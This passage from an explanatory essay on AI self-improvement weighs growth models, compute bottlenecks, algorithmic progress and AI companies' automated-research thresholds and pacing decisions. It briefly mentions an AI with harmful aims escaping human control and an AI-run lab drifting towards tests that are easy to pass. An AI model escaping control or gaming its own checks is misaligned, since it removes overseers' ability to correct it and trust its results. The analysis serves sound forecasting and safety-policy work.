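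Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that drew each uncertain input at random, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker side 80% of the time. Explosions never occurred when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but occurred 85% of the time when it was in its fastest fifth.

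The 49% is best read as a measure of uncertainty about the inputs. The capability estimate combines METR's time horizon with an assumption about how many research tasks exceed a given length. Success rates on real research tasks suggest that the horizon overstates what agents can do at work. If it also overstates how fast they are improving, the estimated capability returns are too high. The model also counts only the compute used to run AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

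Tadepalli's even odds are compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength over a recent period, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli considers what would eventually happen if present trends in efficiency and capability continued until AI did nearly all of it. A loop could be well below the threshold in 2026 and above it later.

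### Adding money and chips to the loop

The analysis so far has held the stock of chips fixed to isolate the effect of better software. In practice, better models earn money that buys more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both this economic feedback and the way research in one field helps another. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

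Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.7%, and a 1% increase in the stock of chips raises the rate of chip production by 0.7%. Each loop is below the threshold of 1, so its growth would slow if the other stood still. Now suppose 1% more of either also raises the other's rate by 0.4%. When both grow by 1%, both rates rise by 1.1%, and the combined system accelerates. With many linked inputs, the system accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of a table of all these effects, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

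In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. The result depends on fully automating software research, which no company has done, but it suggests that estimates of the software loop alone could miss much of the feedback.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated the work: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds because building a second factory does not require a new idea, so production suffers less from ideas getting harder to find. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek likewise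 conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research might not.

The economic loops are slower because factories and power supplies take years to build. They are already running within individual companies, since AI developers use revenue and investors' money to buy more chips. A company's progress could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if its software loop were too weak to sustain the acceleration alone, as long as customers and investors kept paying for the hardware.

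## What separates bounded improvement from unbounded takeoff

A self-improvement loop that is accelerating today may weaken as the system becomes more capable. From outside, a short burst of progress and the start of a takeoff could look the same for months. To distinguish them in advance, some researchers look at what a system can change about itself, and others look at how its rate of improvement changes as it improves.

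### Structure or growth

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard such as a set of tests, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself". They expect the bounded kind to converge and consider the open-ended kind "divergent in principle". Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind, and very few systems improve without any human review.

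The alternative test is whether the loop meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and keeps meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop can meet the condition at one level of ability but not at a higher one, because the elasticities change. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion therefore requires the growth rate to keep rising as technology advances, no matter how advanced it already is.

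A loop can fail this test for takeoff and still improve without limit, as in the growth equation with *k* = 0.5.

The table applies both definitions to three systems.

| System | Standard of success | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing chess | The rules of chess, which it cannot change | Skill at chess doesn't help it design a better learning method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own tools | A benchmark that people chose, with a maximum of 100% | Improved agents made better edits, but the underlying model stayed fixed |
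| A laboratory run by AI | Possibly the AI's own, if it chooses the tests | Depends on whether the loop condition keeps holding |

AlphaZero is bounded under either definition. The coding agent is harder to classify under the structural definition, because it changes part of the process that improves it but not the benchmark. Under the growth definition it is bounded, because the fixed model and the benchmark's maximum score both limit how far it can improve.

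The AI-run laboratory can be bounded under one definition and unbounded under the other. If it always pursues a fixed goal set by people, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level, it is bounded by structure, but its efficiency could still grow explosively. If it instead rewrites its own tests, it might discover better goals, or it might drift towards tests that are easy to pass, much as Pu and colleagues' solvers learned to agree on wrong answers.

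In Tadepalli's model, an explosion doesn't require full autonomy. It can happen even though people always keep some share of the research tasks. Growth is therefore a better test for a takeoff than the loop's structure. The structure matters more for control, because people may not notice that a system that sets its own standards has stopped pursuing what they wanted.

### Researchers without enough chips

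A company that automated its research could have millions of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra labour can replace compute for experiments. The table shows total research effort as labour grows and research compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

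| Research labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When *σ* is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when *σ* is below 1, an explosion is possible only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that this alone would cause it. They think this is unlikely, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

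One estimate of *σ*, which measures how easily compute and workers can replace each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. The more the companies responded by buying compute instead of hiring, the higher the estimate of *σ*. The result was 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

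Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the companies' leading models, instead of raw compute. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow. This measure gave an estimate for *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is actually zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

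The data can't settle which version is right, because they include only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption determines how many large experiments a company could run, which the second version depends on. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

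Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments. If a run at one-thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small runs.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

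Small training runs can badly underestimate how much a new method helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

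Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The biggest such change was replacing LSTMs, older neural networks that read text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain. Multiplying this by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training data, and by 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at every scale, gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold.

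These results imply that a company would lose a major source of algorithmic progress if it stopped adding training compute. It might also overlook a good method because the method looked unimpressive in small tests. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating the trend to training runs many thousands of times larger. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other progress since 2023.

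Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is ability, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *T* training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further does nothing until the company gets more chips, however quickly AI researchers find new algorithms.

A good reply is that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do them. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale it can already run, as university groups already do. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, but past rates of progress would be a poor guide to it.

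*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is more pessimistic. It assumes that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so if the horizon doubles every four months and compute growth halves, the horizon will double every eight. It combines this assumption with OpenAI's spending forecasts and predicts delays that are longest for long tasks and high reliability. The forecast would fail if automated research weakened the link between compute and progress, as a self-sustaining software loop would.

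Chips also depend on money and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop could continue despite a shortage of new data centres only if the methods it produced worked on existing ones.

### When AI improves only part of the work

Training a model involves many processes, and AI may speed up some much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where two necessary processes have costs that add up:

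1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Here *A* is overall efficiency, *A*₁ is the efficiency of a process that AI can't improve, and *A*₂ is the efficiency of one it can. Suppose the two processes initially use 10 and 90 units of compute. In each round, AI halves the compute that the second process uses. Each round takes 30% less time than the one before.

| Round | Length in weeks | Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Growth per week |
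|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90 | 100 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 10.0 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 8.6% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 7.2% |

Growth speeds up for four rounds and then slows, even though AI is improving its part of the work faster than ever. After about 33 weeks, AI's part requires no resources, but the other process still requires 10 units, so overall efficiency can't rise more than tenfold. The example probably overstates AI's gains, because its improvements would likely stop accelerating once overall progress had slowed.

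Progress slows because the improved process becomes a smaller share of the total cost. At first it accounts for 90%, so making it 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.9%. After six rounds, the same improvement adds only about 0.12%. To start another burst, AI would have to learn to improve the process that now limits progress.

A burst can also end because one algorithm is close to its limit. If code runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect code would only be twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

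Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs. This makes the pattern in the table plausible for the next few years, and it means that several quarters of faster growth would be weak evidence of a takeoff. Researchers would learn more by measuring how much AI improves each part of the process, especially the slowest.

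### Data and narrow skill

Training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad web pages seems to be a one-time gain, but developers are still learning how to build good practice tasks for reinforcement learning. AI could help build them, so self-generated problems might ease a data shortage in the research loop as well as keep the training loop going.

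Self-generated problems work best where a computer can check the answers, so they may relieve the shortage for only some skills. Cunningham and colleagues' loop condition requires only a narrow ability to improve algorithms, not the broad ability that matters in the rest of the economy.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once this year, twice next year and four times the year after. Suppose also that each doubling adds 0.5 doublings of broad ability in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Broad ability then gains 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 doublings in those years, so broad progress slows even though the research loop is accelerating. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and design new materials while making little progress at management or medicine.

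An AI that is excellent at improving algorithms could also get better at fields with little data, by discovering an algorithm that learns from very few examples. Narrow skill is therefore a reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't guarantee that an acceleration will stay narrow.

### How large a bounded burst could be

A bounded improvement process can still have a very high limit. AlphaZero's improvement was bounded, but it became far better at chess than any person. The practical question is how much AI could improve before diminishing returns or physical limits stopped it.

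In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and that the stock of chips stayed fixed. Their estimate depended on how much automation sped up research at the start, how quickly returns diminished and how far software was from its limits. They gave a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The inputs were largely guesses, so these odds are best read as showing how uncertain the size of the explosion is.

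Even the burst in the table could matter. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the burst's tenfold gain would fit about two and a half years of progress into under eight months. A company six months ahead of a rival would normally be about 1.6 times as efficient. If only the leader had the burst, it would finish almost nine times as efficient as its rival.

The rival might have its own burst later, but the harm could already be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. An AI with harmful aims would likewise need only enough ability to escape human control, and a limit on its improvement would make little difference after that.

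### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed as much about where a sudden increase in ability would happen as about how fast it would be. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He cited human evolution as evidence that a small change can have enormous effects. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. An AI might also find a key insight or take over large amounts of unused computing power.

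Hanson thought ability came mostly from a huge number of small innovations and from accumulated knowledge. No single project would have enough of these to outgrow the rest of the world, because even the best projects depend on buying and borrowing what others have made. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), however, Hanson noted that farming and industry had each greatly sped up economic growth. Another change of that size could make the world economy double every week to month, but many organisations would share in the growth.

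The development of language models has mostly fit Hanson's view. They need enormous amounts of data and compute, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. But Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, which looks more like Yudkowsky's few powerful insights than Hanson's many small ones. Those innovations produced only small gains without a lot of compute, so a small hidden project could not have made much use of them. The more realistic version of Yudkowsky's scenario now involves a large company whose unreleased models improve much faster than its rivals'.

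### Where companies draw the line

AI companies can't wait for a theory that predicts takeoff, so their safety policies use signs they can observe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research. The company crosses it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

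To count as dramatic, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the doubling refers to progress in what models can do, not to researchers' productivity.

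In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two ordinary years. If compute still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold to reach that, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "high" and a "critical" level for AI self-improvement. Models reach the high level if they help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. They reach the critical level if they can outperform human research scientists, or if they cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustain that for several months.

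OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a test of autonomy with a test of speed. OpenAI's highest level requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. Neither speed test holds chips and staff fixed, so a company could meet one without a self-sustaining loop. That is reasonable for a safety policy, because fast progress leaves less time for safeguards whatever causes it.

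### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. In early November, in documents for its sale of shares, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the current version. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed that version. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version of the assessment.

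METR's central estimate for the index is a 1.9-fold increase in pace, just below the required doubling, and its range includes values above and below that threshold. The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and because automation need only be a plausible cause. The baseline is a reason for caution, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, and METR warned that its own baseline period might have been unusually slow. On the published evidence, Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, according to ETV Bharat.

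Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such an extrapolation could fail, as in the example with two processes, where growth sped up for four rounds before a part that AI couldn't improve slowed it down. Zvi nevertheless considers the outlook grim, citing the lack of clear bottlenecks in METR's findings.

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. The policy describes plans to strengthen security, keep central records of all critical development work and have outsiders review its risk reports. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own, because less careful developers could then set the pace of AI development.

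### The six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects would continue.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible if research continues during the delay. If algorithmic progress makes training 2.5 times more efficient each year, six weeks of progress makes it about 11% more efficient, so a run that starts late can use better methods. AI also keeps helping with that research while the large training run is on hold.

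Amodei announced another measure that acts more directly on the loop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model arrived every two months, it would start helping with the next one almost a quarter of the way through the cycle. The slowdown would depend on how much better the new model was than the one researchers were already using.
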